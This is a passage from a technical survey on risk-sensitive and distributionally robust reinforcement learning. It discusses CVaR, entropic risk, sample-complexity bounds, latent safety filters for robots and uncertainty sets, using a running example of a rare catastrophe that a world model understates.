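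With β = 0.00001, the catastrophe's weight is exp(10), or about 22,000. Multiplying that by the true probability of 1 in 10,000 gives 2.2, which is more than the total weight of the safe trips. Multiplying it by the modelled probability gives only 0.0022. The entropic risk is therefore about 116,000 in reality and 220 in the model.

| Objective | Reality | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 100 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
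| CVaR, α = 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.000001 | 172 | 0.17 | 172 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.00001 | 116,000 | 220 | 116,000 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.0001 | 908,000 | 839,000 | 69,000 |

The gap shrinks again in the last row because the agent is so cautious that probabilities hardly matter. It treats any possible outcome as almost certain, so it would also reject most roads worth taking.

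Caution can still lead to the right choice. With β = 0.00001, the agent puts the shortcut's risk at 220, above the safe road's cost of 10, and stays on the safe road. But it would take the shortcut to save 500, whereas with the true probabilities it would not take it even to save 100,000. A designer who raises β to compensate for a bad model is guessing how bad the model is. More caution does not help if the model gives the catastrophe zero probability, because CVaR and entropic risk are then both zero at every setting.

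A cautious objective therefore needs a better model than a neutral one does. The rule of three shows how much more evidence it takes to justify the shortcut:

| Objective | Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe | Clean trips needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.00001 | 1 in 220 million | 660 million |

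Caution gives some protection to an agent whose final goal is a low expected cost, because lowering the entropic risk under the model also lowers the Donsker-Varadhan upper bound on the true expected cost.

### How far an error can move CVaR

A small total variation distance limits the error in CVaR, but much less tightly than it limits the error in the mean. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a short proof. Let w be the best choice under the model Q. It may not be the best choice under reality P, so using it there can only give too high a value:

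CVaR under P ≤ w + E_P[ max(X − w, 0) ] / α

CVaR under Q = w + E_Q[ max(X − w, 0) ] / α

When we subtract the second line from the first, w cancels. What remains is the difference between two averages of the same function, divided by α. That function varies by no more than the range of costs, so if the total variation is ε, the dual-class rule gives

CVaR under P − CVaR under Q ≤ ε × (cost range) / α

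Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction. The bound for the mean is ε × (cost range), so averaging over only the worst 1% of outcomes makes the bound 100 times larger. For the shortcut, the CVaR bound is 9,990, which exactly equals the gap.

Replacing the cost by its exponential gives a similar bound for entropic risk when costs start at 0:

error ≤ (1/β) × ln( 1 + ε × (exp(β × cost range) − 1) )

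Guaranteeing an error below 1 on a single trip requires a total variation of at most about 10⁻⁶ for the mean, 10⁻⁸ for CVaR at 1%, and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for entropic risk with β = 0.00001. Under the maximum-likelihood guarantee, where the required data grows as 1/ε², meeting the CVaR target takes 10,000 times as much data as meeting the target for the mean.

On the test sequence, total variation tends to zero while the gap in CVaR at 1% tends to 100. The gap in entropic risk grows without limit, roughly as ln(n)/β.

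Pariente and Indelman prove a one-sided version that uses the model's own CVaR. If the cumulative probabilities of the two costs differ by at most ε, and ε is below α, then

CVaR_α in reality ≤ (ε/α) × (maximum cost) + (1 − ε/α) × CVaR_(α−ε) in the model

The proof moves a probability of ε to the highest possible cost, then averages the costs over the worst fraction α of outcomes. (At α = 100%, this is the worst expected cost among all models within total variation ε, which *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) uses for planning.) Once ε reaches α, the bound is the maximum cost. So if an evaluator knows only that a model's total variation from reality is at most 0.05, the model gives no upper limit on CVaR at 1% below the 1,000,000 that a catastrophe costs. The corresponding limit on the mean is about 50,000, which is loose but still informative.

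Pariente and Indelman also apply the bound to samples. In that case ε is the sampling error √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ), where n is the number of samples and δ is the failure probability. With δ = 5%, this error falls below 1%, and the bound falls below the maximum cost, only after about 15,000 trips.

A model that gives the correct expected value for every policy is sufficient for an agent that minimises expected cost, but *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that it is not sufficient in general for a risk-sensitive agent. For example, suppose a model replaces the shortcut's small chance of catastrophe with a certain cost of 100. The expected cost is unchanged, but CVaR at 1% falls from 10,000 to 100. The value-aware training described earlier has this problem because it considers only expected values.

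### From exponential costs to sample complexity

Entropic risk entered control theory through work by Howard and Matheson in 1972 on Markov decision processes with exponential utility. Its great advantage is that the exponential of a sum is a product. If Z(s) is the expected exponential of β times all future cost from state s, then without discounting

Z(s) = exp(β c(s, a)) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) Z(s′)

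so an agent can plan backwards one step at a time, as it would for ordinary expected cost. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, cite a 2023 result that entropic risk is the only measure based on a utility function that allows consistent planning of this kind.

Discounting complicates matters. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, distinguish two objectives. One applies entropic risk once, to the whole discounted sum of costs. The other applies it at every step:

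V(s) = c(s, a) + (γ/β) × ln Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp(β V(s′))

The difference is large for a distant catastrophe. Suppose the shortcut's gamble lies 100 steps ahead, with γ = 0.99 and β = 0.00001. The first objective discounts the loss to about 366,000 before exponentiating, which gives a risk of 378. The recursive objective calculates the risk at the full loss and then discounts it to about 42,600. Mortensen and Talebi note that the first is easier to interpret but may let an agent enter high-risk states, and can lead to plans that the agent would later revise. The recursive version discourages entering such states at every step, which may be too conservative for some uses. They study the recursive version because it keeps the step-by-step structure.

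Their question is how many samples an agent needs to learn a near-optimal policy. The agent has access to a simulator that can draw a next state from any of S states and A actions. Their algorithm draws equally often from every pair, uses the observed frequencies as its world model, and plans in that model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ). To estimate the optimal values to within ε, the algorithm needs at most about

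SA / ( ε² (1 − γ)² β² ) × exp( 2|β| / (1 − γ) )

samples, while every possible algorithm needs at least about

SA / ( ε² β² ) × exp( |β| / (1 − γ) )

in the worst case. For an agent that cares only about the expected total, the number is about SA / ( ε² (1 − γ)³ ), with no exponential. The exponential dependence on |β|/(1 − γ) is therefore a real cost of caution and not a defect of the algorithm.

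That left a factor of exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) between the two bounds. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) removed this factor in October by analysing the same algorithm more carefully. For learning values, the bounds still differ by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)². For learning a policy, the upper bound has an extra factor of S or 1/(1 − γ)², whichever is smaller.

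The table shows bounds on the number of samples per state and action for learning values with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Bound | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total only | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Entropic risk, lower bound | 2 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Entropic risk, upper bound of Bahrami and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Entropic risk, earlier upper bound | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10³¹ |

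Tripling β raises the lower bound by a factor of about 50 million. The bound is for the worst case, so an agent in a benign environment may need far fewer samples.

Essakine and Vernade's proof of a similar lower bound shows where the exponential comes from. In their setting, an episode lasts H steps and the agent can reach a state only by acting. In their hard environment, only one of many combinations of time, state and action gives the agent a better chance of ending in a good state, which yields a reward at every remaining step. For a cautious agent, they set the probability of failure to about exp(−|β|H). A failure then carries about as much weight in the exponential average as all the successes together, so the agent can't ignore it, but the agent needs about exp(|β|H) tries to see one.

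For the rare catastrophe on the shortcut, β times the loss is 10, so the critical probability is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The true probability is above that level and the modelled one is far below it, which is why entropic risk is large in reality but small in the model.

Essakine and Vernade also give an algorithm whose bound matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors when ε is small. The exponent in both bounds depends on the largest total reward possible in an episode, which may be much smaller than H. Learning is therefore hard when this maximum is large, but can be easy even in long episodes when it is small.

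### Extreme-value critics

An early attempt to learn about rare losses from less data was to assume a shape for the tail. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, worked with agents whose critic, the part that evaluates actions, learns the whole distribution of future cost and not just its average. Such critics usually learn a set of quantiles. With N samples, the variance of an estimate of the quantile at level τ is about

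τ(1 − τ) / ( N × f² )

where f is the probability density at that quantile. In the tail f is very small, so the estimate is unreliable exactly where a cautious agent needs it.

The critic learned the lower 96% of the distribution in the usual way and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the rest. According to extreme value theory, the excess over a threshold approaches this form for many distributions as the threshold rises. The agent then minimised CVaR over the worst 5% of cases.

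In the main tests, simulated robots had a 5% chance of a penalty whenever they moved too fast or leaned too far. The table shows how often the trained robots were over the limit:

| Simulated robot | Extreme-value critic | Three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17–41% |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11–56% |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 15–20% |

The improvement is large, though each figure comes from only five trained agents. On Hopper and Walker2d, the new method also earned less reward than any of the earlier ones.

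A 5% chance of a penalty is low only by comparison with the usual benchmarks. These agents trained for 100,000 steps, so an agent that spent a tenth of them over the limit would have received about 500 penalties, compared with one at the shortcut's rate. A fitted tail can smooth out scattered evidence of large losses, but there is little evidence to fit when the data contain no large losses.

### Constraints checked inside a model

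Safe reinforcement learning often adds a constraint instead of changing the objective. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected discounted sum of a separate safety cost below a limit d. Other methods limit the probability of failure or the CVaR of the cost.

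If the agent checks the constraint inside its world model, all three versions can fail in the same way on the shortcut:

| Constraint | Value in the model | Value in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Expected safety cost at most 50 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Probability of catastrophe at most 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| CVaR at 1% at most 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The shortcut satisfies every constraint in the model by a factor of at least 100 but violates all of them in reality. A large margin in the model is therefore evidence of safety only if there is a separate reason to trust the modelled probability.

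We could tighten the limit by a margin equal to the largest error the model might have. With an expected-cost limit of 50 and the exact total variation of 0.0000999, the margin is 99.9, and the agent correctly rejects the shortcut. But if we know only that the total variation is at most 0.05 on every road, the margin is 50,000, and the agent rejects every road, including the safe one.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, require a policy to satisfy its constraint under the worst model in a set around the simulator. They point out that the worst model for the reward may not be the worst for the constraint, so an agent can't simply combine the two into one objective and use the standard method. Their algorithm still finds a policy that satisfies the constraint for every model in the set, but this guarantee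 doesn't cover models outside it.

Testing the finished policy avoids relying on the model. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) includes an algorithm that learns without estimating transition probabilities and then tests its candidate policy on fresh trajectories. It accepts the policy only if the upper confidence bound on every failure probability is within the limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved". For rare catastrophes, it will often return "unresolved". With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the rule of three again requires about 300,000 trajectories without a failure, and they have to come from the real environment or a simulator with the right probabilities.

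### Latent safety filters

A safety filter overrides the agent's main policy only when an action looks dangerous. Recent versions work on robots that use cameras. A world model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z will change. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the robot has failed.

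The filter also needs to know whether failure is still avoidable. It learns a safety value V from imagined rollouts, based on the equation

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. V is thus the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the task policy's next action leads to a state with V above a small threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest V.

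All of this happens inside the world model. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that the fallback policy can learn to exploit the model's errors and so overestimate safety, just as an ordinary planner does. Compression can also hide the danger. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, and the filter then has to treat them alike. For the robot at the ledge, the filter could make the same decision half a centimetre before the edge as half a centimetre beyond it.

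In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model of a simulated car on data that never showed the car entering one of two danger zones. When the car drove into that zone in the model's rollouts, it jumped to a safe position in the next frame. A safety filter trained on such rollouts learns to treat entering the zone as harmless.

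Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero, however spread out that distribution is. If they predict different distributions, the average is more spread out than the individual predictions and u is large. The filter counts any step with u above a threshold as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to avoid such steps.

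The UNISafe filter was tested on a real robot arm playing Jenga, which had to pull a block from a tower and place it on top without a collapse. The training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. The test replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down, this time with a filter that could intervene. The tower fell in 8% of the runs with UNISafe, compared with 82% with a filter that ignored the model's uncertainty. UNISafe also overrode more than twice as many actions as the other filter.

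In a simulated task of pulling the middle block from a stack of three, the differences were smaller. Over 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% with no filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with UNISafe. When Seo and colleagues used a different task policy, trained by imitation, the ordinary filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%, so a filter based on a wrong model can be worse than none. With the same policy, UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 15% but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

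For the simulated car, tracking uncertainty helped most when the training data contained no dangerous states. With only 1,000 safe expert drives, the ordinary filter's balanced accuracy at telling safe states from unsafe ones was 50%, no better than guessing, while UNISafe's was 84%. With 500 random drives added, some of which ended in failure, both scored 97%.

These tests involve situations that are missing from the data, whereas the shortcut is a familiar situation with a rare outcome. If the training data contain 1,000 trips along the shortcut, all safe, the networks will probably all predict that the next trip will be safe, and u will be small. The threshold doesn't help either. It is set by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to guarantee a rate of error, but the error it limits is flagging familiar steps as unfamiliar, not missing a danger.

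Even with a perfect world model, the filter might not prevent a catastrophe. Seo and his co-authors acknowledge that their safety equation does not account for randomness in the outcome and so optimises an average. If a safe arrival has a margin of 1 and a catastrophe a margin of −1, the average margin on the shortcut is 0.9998 with the true probability. The filter would let the robot take the shortcut, because the margin reflects whether a failure occurred but not its cost of 1,000,000.

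They also concede that a prediction can be wrong even where the networks agree. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car crashed with UNISafe and the other filters they tested.

Their own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras then show. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value of any latent state within that radius. When predictions become less accurate, the radius grows and the filter intervenes earlier, which in this case steered the car away from the obstacle. The method also led to fewer failures than earlier filters in tests with robot hardware.

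The approach works when a model's errors appear before the harm, as on a slippery road. On the shortcut, every safe trip matches the prediction, so the radius stays small until the catastrophe happens. Cao and Bansal guarantee only that errors exceed the radius on a limited fraction of steps, and a single catastrophe in 10,000 trips would not violate that guarantee.

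## Planning against every model within a given distance

An agent can guard against a faulty world model by assuming that the model may be wrong by up to a stated distance. It gathers every model within that distance into an *uncertainty set* and picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the set. If the set contains the true model, the policy's actual expected loss can't exceed that worst case. The choice of distance determines which catastrophes the agent prepares for.

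### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process replaces the model's prediction for each state and action with a set U(s, a) of distributions over the next state. This set is usually a ball containing every distribution within a fixed distance of the prediction. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses such sets for agents that train in a simulator and are then used in a different environment.

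We can picture an adversary who picks a distribution from U(s, a) after every action. The lowest worst-case cost then satisfies the robust Bellman equation, which goes back to work by Iyengar in 2005:

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ × max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

Apart from the inner maximum, this is the ordinary equation for planning, and an agent can solve it in the same step-by-step way.

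The equation relies on *rectangularity*, the assumption that the adversary's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* that the problem can be NP-hard without this assumption, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Rectangularity also adds some pessimism. If one road is dangerous in an east wind and another in a west wind, a rectangular set lets the adversary make both dangerous at once.

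The pessimism also builds up over time. If the adversary can choose any prediction within a total variation ball of radius 0.01 at each step, it can cause a catastrophe with probability 0.01 per step, or about 63% within 100 steps.

### What a ball of radius 0.01 contains

The shortcut's model gives the catastrophe a probability q of 1 in 10 million. For a ball of radius 0.01 around that model, the table shows the highest probability p that any model in the ball gives to the catastrophe. It also shows what happens if the central model gives the catastrophe zero probability.

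| Distance | Highest p | Worst-case expected cost | Highest p if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| KL(P ‖ Q) | 0.0012 | 1,190 | 0 |
| KL(Q ‖ P) | 0.00995 | 9,950 | 0.00995 |
| Chi-squared | 0.00003 | 32 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | 1.01 in 10 million | 0.101 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, all outcomes 1 apart | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein, catastrophe 1 cm from safety, in metres | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
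| Wasserstein, difference in cost | 1.1 in 10 million | 0.11 | 0.1 in 10 million |

With only two outcomes, each entry comes from one inequality:

- *Total variation.* p − q ≤ 0.01, so p can be 0.0100001.
- *KL(P ‖ Q).* p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.01. At p = 0.00119 the first term is 0.01119 and the second −0.00119, which together use up the radius.
- *KL(Q ‖ P).* Almost all the weight is now on safe arrival, so the condition is close to −ln(1 − p) ≤ 0.01, and p can be 1 − exp(−0.01).
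- *Chi-squared.* (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ 0.01, so p − q can be the square root of 0.01 × q, or 0.0000316.
- *Log-ratio.* p ≤ q × exp(0.01), which is 1% above q.
- *Wasserstein.* (p − q) × (distance from safety to catastrophe) ≤ 0.01. If the catastrophe is 1 cm away, moving all the probability there uses no more than the radius.

The choice of distance also determines how much the highest p depends on q, the model's probability. If q were a million times smaller, the highest p would stay the same for total variation, fall only to 0.0005 for KL(P ‖ Q), fall a thousandfold for chi-squared, and fall a millionfold for the log-ratio distance.

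A common radius of 0.01 is arbitrary. We could instead give each ball the smallest radius at which it contains the truth, which is 0.0001 for total variation, 0.00059 for KL(P ‖ Q), 0.0998 for chi-squared and 6.9 for the log-ratio distance. The worst-case cost would then be 100 in all four, because the shortcut's model has no other errors. But a designer who knew these radii would already know the size of the model's error. Without that knowledge, a radius of 0.01 looks equally small in every row, even though the worst-case cost ranges from 0.101 to 1,000,000.

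### Outcomes outside the support

The last column of the table divides the distances into two groups. A ball defined by KL(P ‖ Q), chi-squared or the log-ratio distance contains only outcomes that the central model already considers possible. Total variation and Wasserstein balls can contain any outcome. (Lu and colleagues point out that many earlier papers on total variation sets used a definition that also rules out new outcomes, so the name alone doesn't settle the matter.)

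A total variation ball doesn't make the agent avoid the shortcut. With a radius of 0.01 around each road's prediction, the adversary can move 0.01 of the probability to a catastrophe on either road. The worst-case loss is then about 10,000 on the shortcut and about 10,010 on the safe road, so the agent takes the shortcut. A larger radius adds nearly the same amount to both losses, so the agent makes the same choice at every radius below 0.99.

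With KL(P ‖ Q), the agent correctly takes the safe road if the model gives a catastrophe there zero probability, because that road's worst case remains 10, against 1,190 for the shortcut. This works only because the model already gives the two roads different catastrophe probabilities. If a developer had given every road a minimum catastrophe probability of 1 in 10 million, the KL worst cases would be about 1,190 for the shortcut and 1,200 for the safe road, and the agent would take the shortcut again. If the model had left the catastrophe out of the shortcut's outcomes, every model in a KL ball of any radius would leave it out too.

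KL(Q ‖ P) swaps the roles of the two distributions and so behaves differently. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, study balls of this kind around the observed data. They note that a ball of radius r always contains a distribution that follows the data with probability exp(−r) and otherwise produces any chosen outcome. After n safe trips, a radius of (ln 20)/n allows a catastrophe probability of up to 1 − exp(−3/n), or about 3/n, which is the rule of three again. This direction of KL therefore gives a bound on the probability of an unseen catastrophe close to the one a statistician would use, but it also gives the same bound for every road with the same record.

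### Risk measures as worst cases

A risk-sensitive agent is often doing the same calculation as a robust one. The Donsker-Varadhan formula, rearranged, says that entropic risk is a worst case in which the adversary may choose any distribution R but pays for its KL divergence from the model:

(1/β) ln E_Q[ exp(β × cost) ] = max over R of { E_R[cost] − KL(R ‖ Q)/β }

On the shortcut, with β = 0.00001, the adversary incurs a penalty of 100,000 per nat of divergence from the model. Its best choice is to raise the probability of a catastrophe to about 0.0022, which brings the expected cost to about 2,200. The divergence is then 0.0198 nats, so the penalty is 1,980. Subtracting the penalty from the expected cost leaves 220, which is the entropic risk calculated earlier from the model. Applying the same identity at every step turns the recursive entropic objective into a robust Bellman equation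 with a divergence penalty instead of a fixed radius.

With a fixed radius δ, the worst-case expected cost equals the earlier Donsker-Varadhan bound at the β that makes the bound smallest. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute the worst case without searching through distributions. For the ball of radius 0.01, that β is about 0.0000094. The entropic risk is then 127 and the divergence term, δ/β, is 1,065, which add up to about 1,190, the value in the table.

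CVaR corresponds to a cap on the probability ratio. Suppose the adversary may multiply the model's probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. It will raise the costliest outcomes to the cap and remove the cheapest ones altogether, which leaves the average over the worst fraction α of cases. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, add that every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some convex set of models. (Coherent measures are those that satisfy a standard list of axioms, among them that doubling all the costs doubles the risk. Entropic risk breaks that one, which is why it needs a fee.)

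So α can be read as reflecting how far the model might understate the catastrophe's probability. CVaR at 1% guards against an understatement by a factor of 100. For the shortcut, it raises the modelled probability to 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss to 10, which is the break-even point. CVaR at 0.1% guards against a factor of 1,000 and gives an expected loss of 100, which is the true value. A designer who suspects errors of that size has a reason to choose 0.1% even without being risk-averse.

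### Learning a robust policy by trial and error

An agent trained in one environment may have to prepare for states it never reaches there. Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift, and they show with a very small example that it can make learning impossible.

The example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives 0. An episode lasts three steps and begins in the good state. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state, but the agent cannot learn which because it never leaves the good state in training. The uncertainty set is a total variation ball of radius ρ, so the adversary can send the agent to the bad state with probability ρ.

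The agent can only guess what to do there, and more training doesn't help. If the right action leads back with probability 0.9, the wrong one with probability 0.1, and ρ is 0.01, a wrong guess lowers the worst-case value by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. Any learning method therefore loses at least 0.004 per episode on average in one of the two possible versions of the environment. With longer episodes of H steps, the total regret over K episodes is at least of order ρHK.

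A simulator that could start in the bad state would solve the problem, but it isn't enough for the training environment to visit that state very occasionally. If the probability of a visit is 2^(−H), the agent needs exponentially many episodes to learn anything about the bad state. Farhat and colleagues show that the same difficulty arises when several agents learn together. They also prove that even without support shift, the regret can grow with the square root of the number of joint actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

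The agent here doesn't know how to recover, but after some catastrophes recovery is impossible. Lu and colleagues use this to avoid the result. In its simplest form, their assumption is that the environment has *fail states*, which give no reward and which the agent can never leave. The more general version requires only that the lowest worst-case value of any state be zero. The adversary will then send its share ρ of the probability to a state whose value is known to be zero, where the agent has nothing to learn.

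The worst case over the total variation ball becomes (1 − ρ) times the worst case over a second set of models, in which no outcome can be more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training, so outcomes with zero probability in training remain impossible. The worst case over this second set is the average reward over the worst fraction 1 − ρ of cases, which is the reward version of CVaR.

Under this assumption, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

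min(H, 1/ρ) × H² × S × A / ε²

for S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Surprisingly, a larger uncertainty set makes learning easier. With H = 100, a radius of 0.1 needs a tenth as many episodes as no uncertainty at all. An adversary that can end the episode with probability 0.1 at every step makes anything more than about ten steps ahead nearly irrelevant, so the agent has less to learn. It would also be a poor planner for the likely case in which nothing goes wrong.

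Lu and colleagues apply the method to stock control, with a single emergency state from which the business doesn't return. Treating the emergency as permanent suits a robot that falls off a ledge and stays there, but not a reactor accident, where what the operators do next matters a great deal.

### How many samples a KL set needs

A KL set can't contain new outcomes, so it avoids that form of support shift, but an agent still has to find the rare outcomes in the set. Wang and colleagues derived limits on how well an agent can do this. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. The agent uses the observed frequencies as its central model and plans against every model in the KL ball around it.

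The number of samples depends on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the simulator. For a radius δ of at most 1, the upper bound is the number needed for ordinary planning, S × A / ((1 − γ)³ε²), multiplied by

min( exp(2δ/p_min), 1 + 2√δ/p_min, 2/p_min ) + √δ/(1 − γ)

If p_min is the shortcut's 1 in 10 million, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, ordinary planning needs about 10¹⁰ samples per state and action. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for KL sets are:

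| Radius in nats | Highest catastrophe probability in the set | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 2.7 in 10 million | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 0.079 | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 16.1 or more | 1 | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |

The best earlier upper bound would be 10¹⁹ samples here. In the first row, robustness requires no extra samples, and Wang and colleagues are the first to prove this for small radii. But a KL ball whose radius equals q only includes models in which the catastrophe is up to about e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as in the original model. Without extra samples, the agent is therefore protected if the catastrophe is 2.7 times as likely as modeled, but not if it is 1,000 times as likely.

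In the middle rows, the difficulty is that the sample may miss outcomes that the simulator can produce. If 1 million draws include no catastrophe, the observed frequency is zero and the KL ball around it excludes the catastrophe. If they include one, the worst case jumps to roughly 0.001 or more. The lower bound for a radius of 1 shows that no algorithm can avoid this problem in the worst case.

The last row differs in kind because once the radius reaches ln(1/p_min), the adversary can make any possible outcome certain, so the agent plans for the worst thing that can happen. It needs to see each outcome only once and can ignore how often it occurs, so the required accuracy ε no longer matters. The agent would refuse the shortcut, along with any other road on which the simulator had ever produced a catastrophe.

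### Costs with no upper limit

So far the catastrophe has had a fixed cost. If costs are unbounded, the adversary can also make the tail heavier, and the distances differ even more. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* works out the highest probability of a cost above x within a ball, as x grows. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, does the same for CVaR over a smaller and smaller worst fraction α. For a model in which the cost exceeds x with probability 1/x³, their results and a direct calculation for total variation give:

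| Set around the model | Highest probability of a cost above x | Worst-case CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | falls like x⁻³ | grows like α^(−1/3) |
| Chi-squared | falls like x^(−3/2) | grows like α^(−2/3) |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | falls like x⁻¹ | grows like α⁻¹ |
| KL(P ‖ Q) | falls like 1/ln x | infinite |
| Total variation, triangular discrimination | never reaches zero | infinite |

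The Wasserstein row is the same for almost any model, even one with a maximum possible cost. Moving probability p from costs near zero to a cost of x uses up p × x of the radius δ, so p can be about δ/x regardless of the model's own tail. The adversary can raise CVaR the most by adding δ/α to every cost in the worst fraction α. For the model in the table and α = 1 in a million, CVaR is 150, and a Wasserstein radius of only 0.1, in units of cost, adds 100,000 to it. The same radius raises the expected cost by at most 0.1, so it affects an agent that cares about the average far less than one that cares about the extreme tail.

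Chi-squared increases CVaR much less when the model's tail is lighter. Deo shows that it eventually doubles CVaR if the tail is exponential and multiplies it by about 1.4 if the tail is Gaussian.

Reducing the radius does not change any of these rates. Kruse and colleagues prove that, for divergences like KL and chi-squared, a small ball contains distributions with the same kinds of tail as a large one. This is because, as in the Brehmer-Strokorb theorem, one can mix a heavy-tailed distribution into the model. If that distribution is at a finite divergence from the model, a small enough share of it keeps the mixture inside the ball.

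The standard divergences seem unsuitable for some common models, such as the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost is normal. Every KL ball around a lognormal contains models with an infinite mean. A chi-squared ball contains no models with power-law tails, and it allows lognormal tails only if the variance of the logarithm is at most about twice that of the original model. A designer therefore has to choose between an infinite worst-case mean and assuming that the original model has the right kind of tail.

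Their alternative is a family of divergences between KL and chi-squared. The designer states the highest power θ for which the average of cost^θ must be finite, and the ball then admits power-law tails that meet this condition and excludes heavier ones. For a lognormal model whose logarithm has variance ½, the divergence weights a large probability ratio y by y × exp(θ√(ln y)), which grows faster than KL's y ln y and more slowly than chi-squared's y². In their example, a model of solar particle events, which matter for the safety of spacecraft crews, the worst case is infinite for every radius under KL but finite under their divergence. θ has to come from expert judgement.

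### The charge of excessive caution

Results like these support a common complaint that robust planning prepares for absurd models and so gives up too much in ordinary conditions. Deo responds by redesigning the set of models. The method estimates the tail at a level where there are still enough data, then extrapolates using extreme value theory. Around this extrapolated model it places a ball that excludes any heavier tail, using a divergence that grows faster than every power of the probability ratio. Deo proves that the worst-case CVaR then grows at the same rate as the true one for any fixed radius. For heavy tails this holds only on a logarithmic scale, so the two can still differ by a large factor. In tests on insurance losses and share returns, these sets gave much lower worst cases than the standard ones without understating the risk.

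The method excludes heavier tails by assuming that the extrapolation is correct. In the earlier example, the danger score rose smoothly through the near misses, but landslides caused a catastrophe without passing through that range. A set built from the near misses would exclude those landslides, so its worst case would be too mild. Deo's sets are a good choice where one process produces both moderate and extreme losses, as is plausible for fire insurance.

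Chan and colleagues defend the standard sets. They show that when an adversary may have corrupted a small share of the data, a set combining KL(Q ‖ P) with total variation is the smallest that contains the true distribution with the required reliability. Shrinking it raises the risk of excluding that distribution. They attribute the sets' caution to the lack of assumptions about the true distribution. Without such assumptions, even this smallest set has an infinite worst-case cost when the cost is unbounded.

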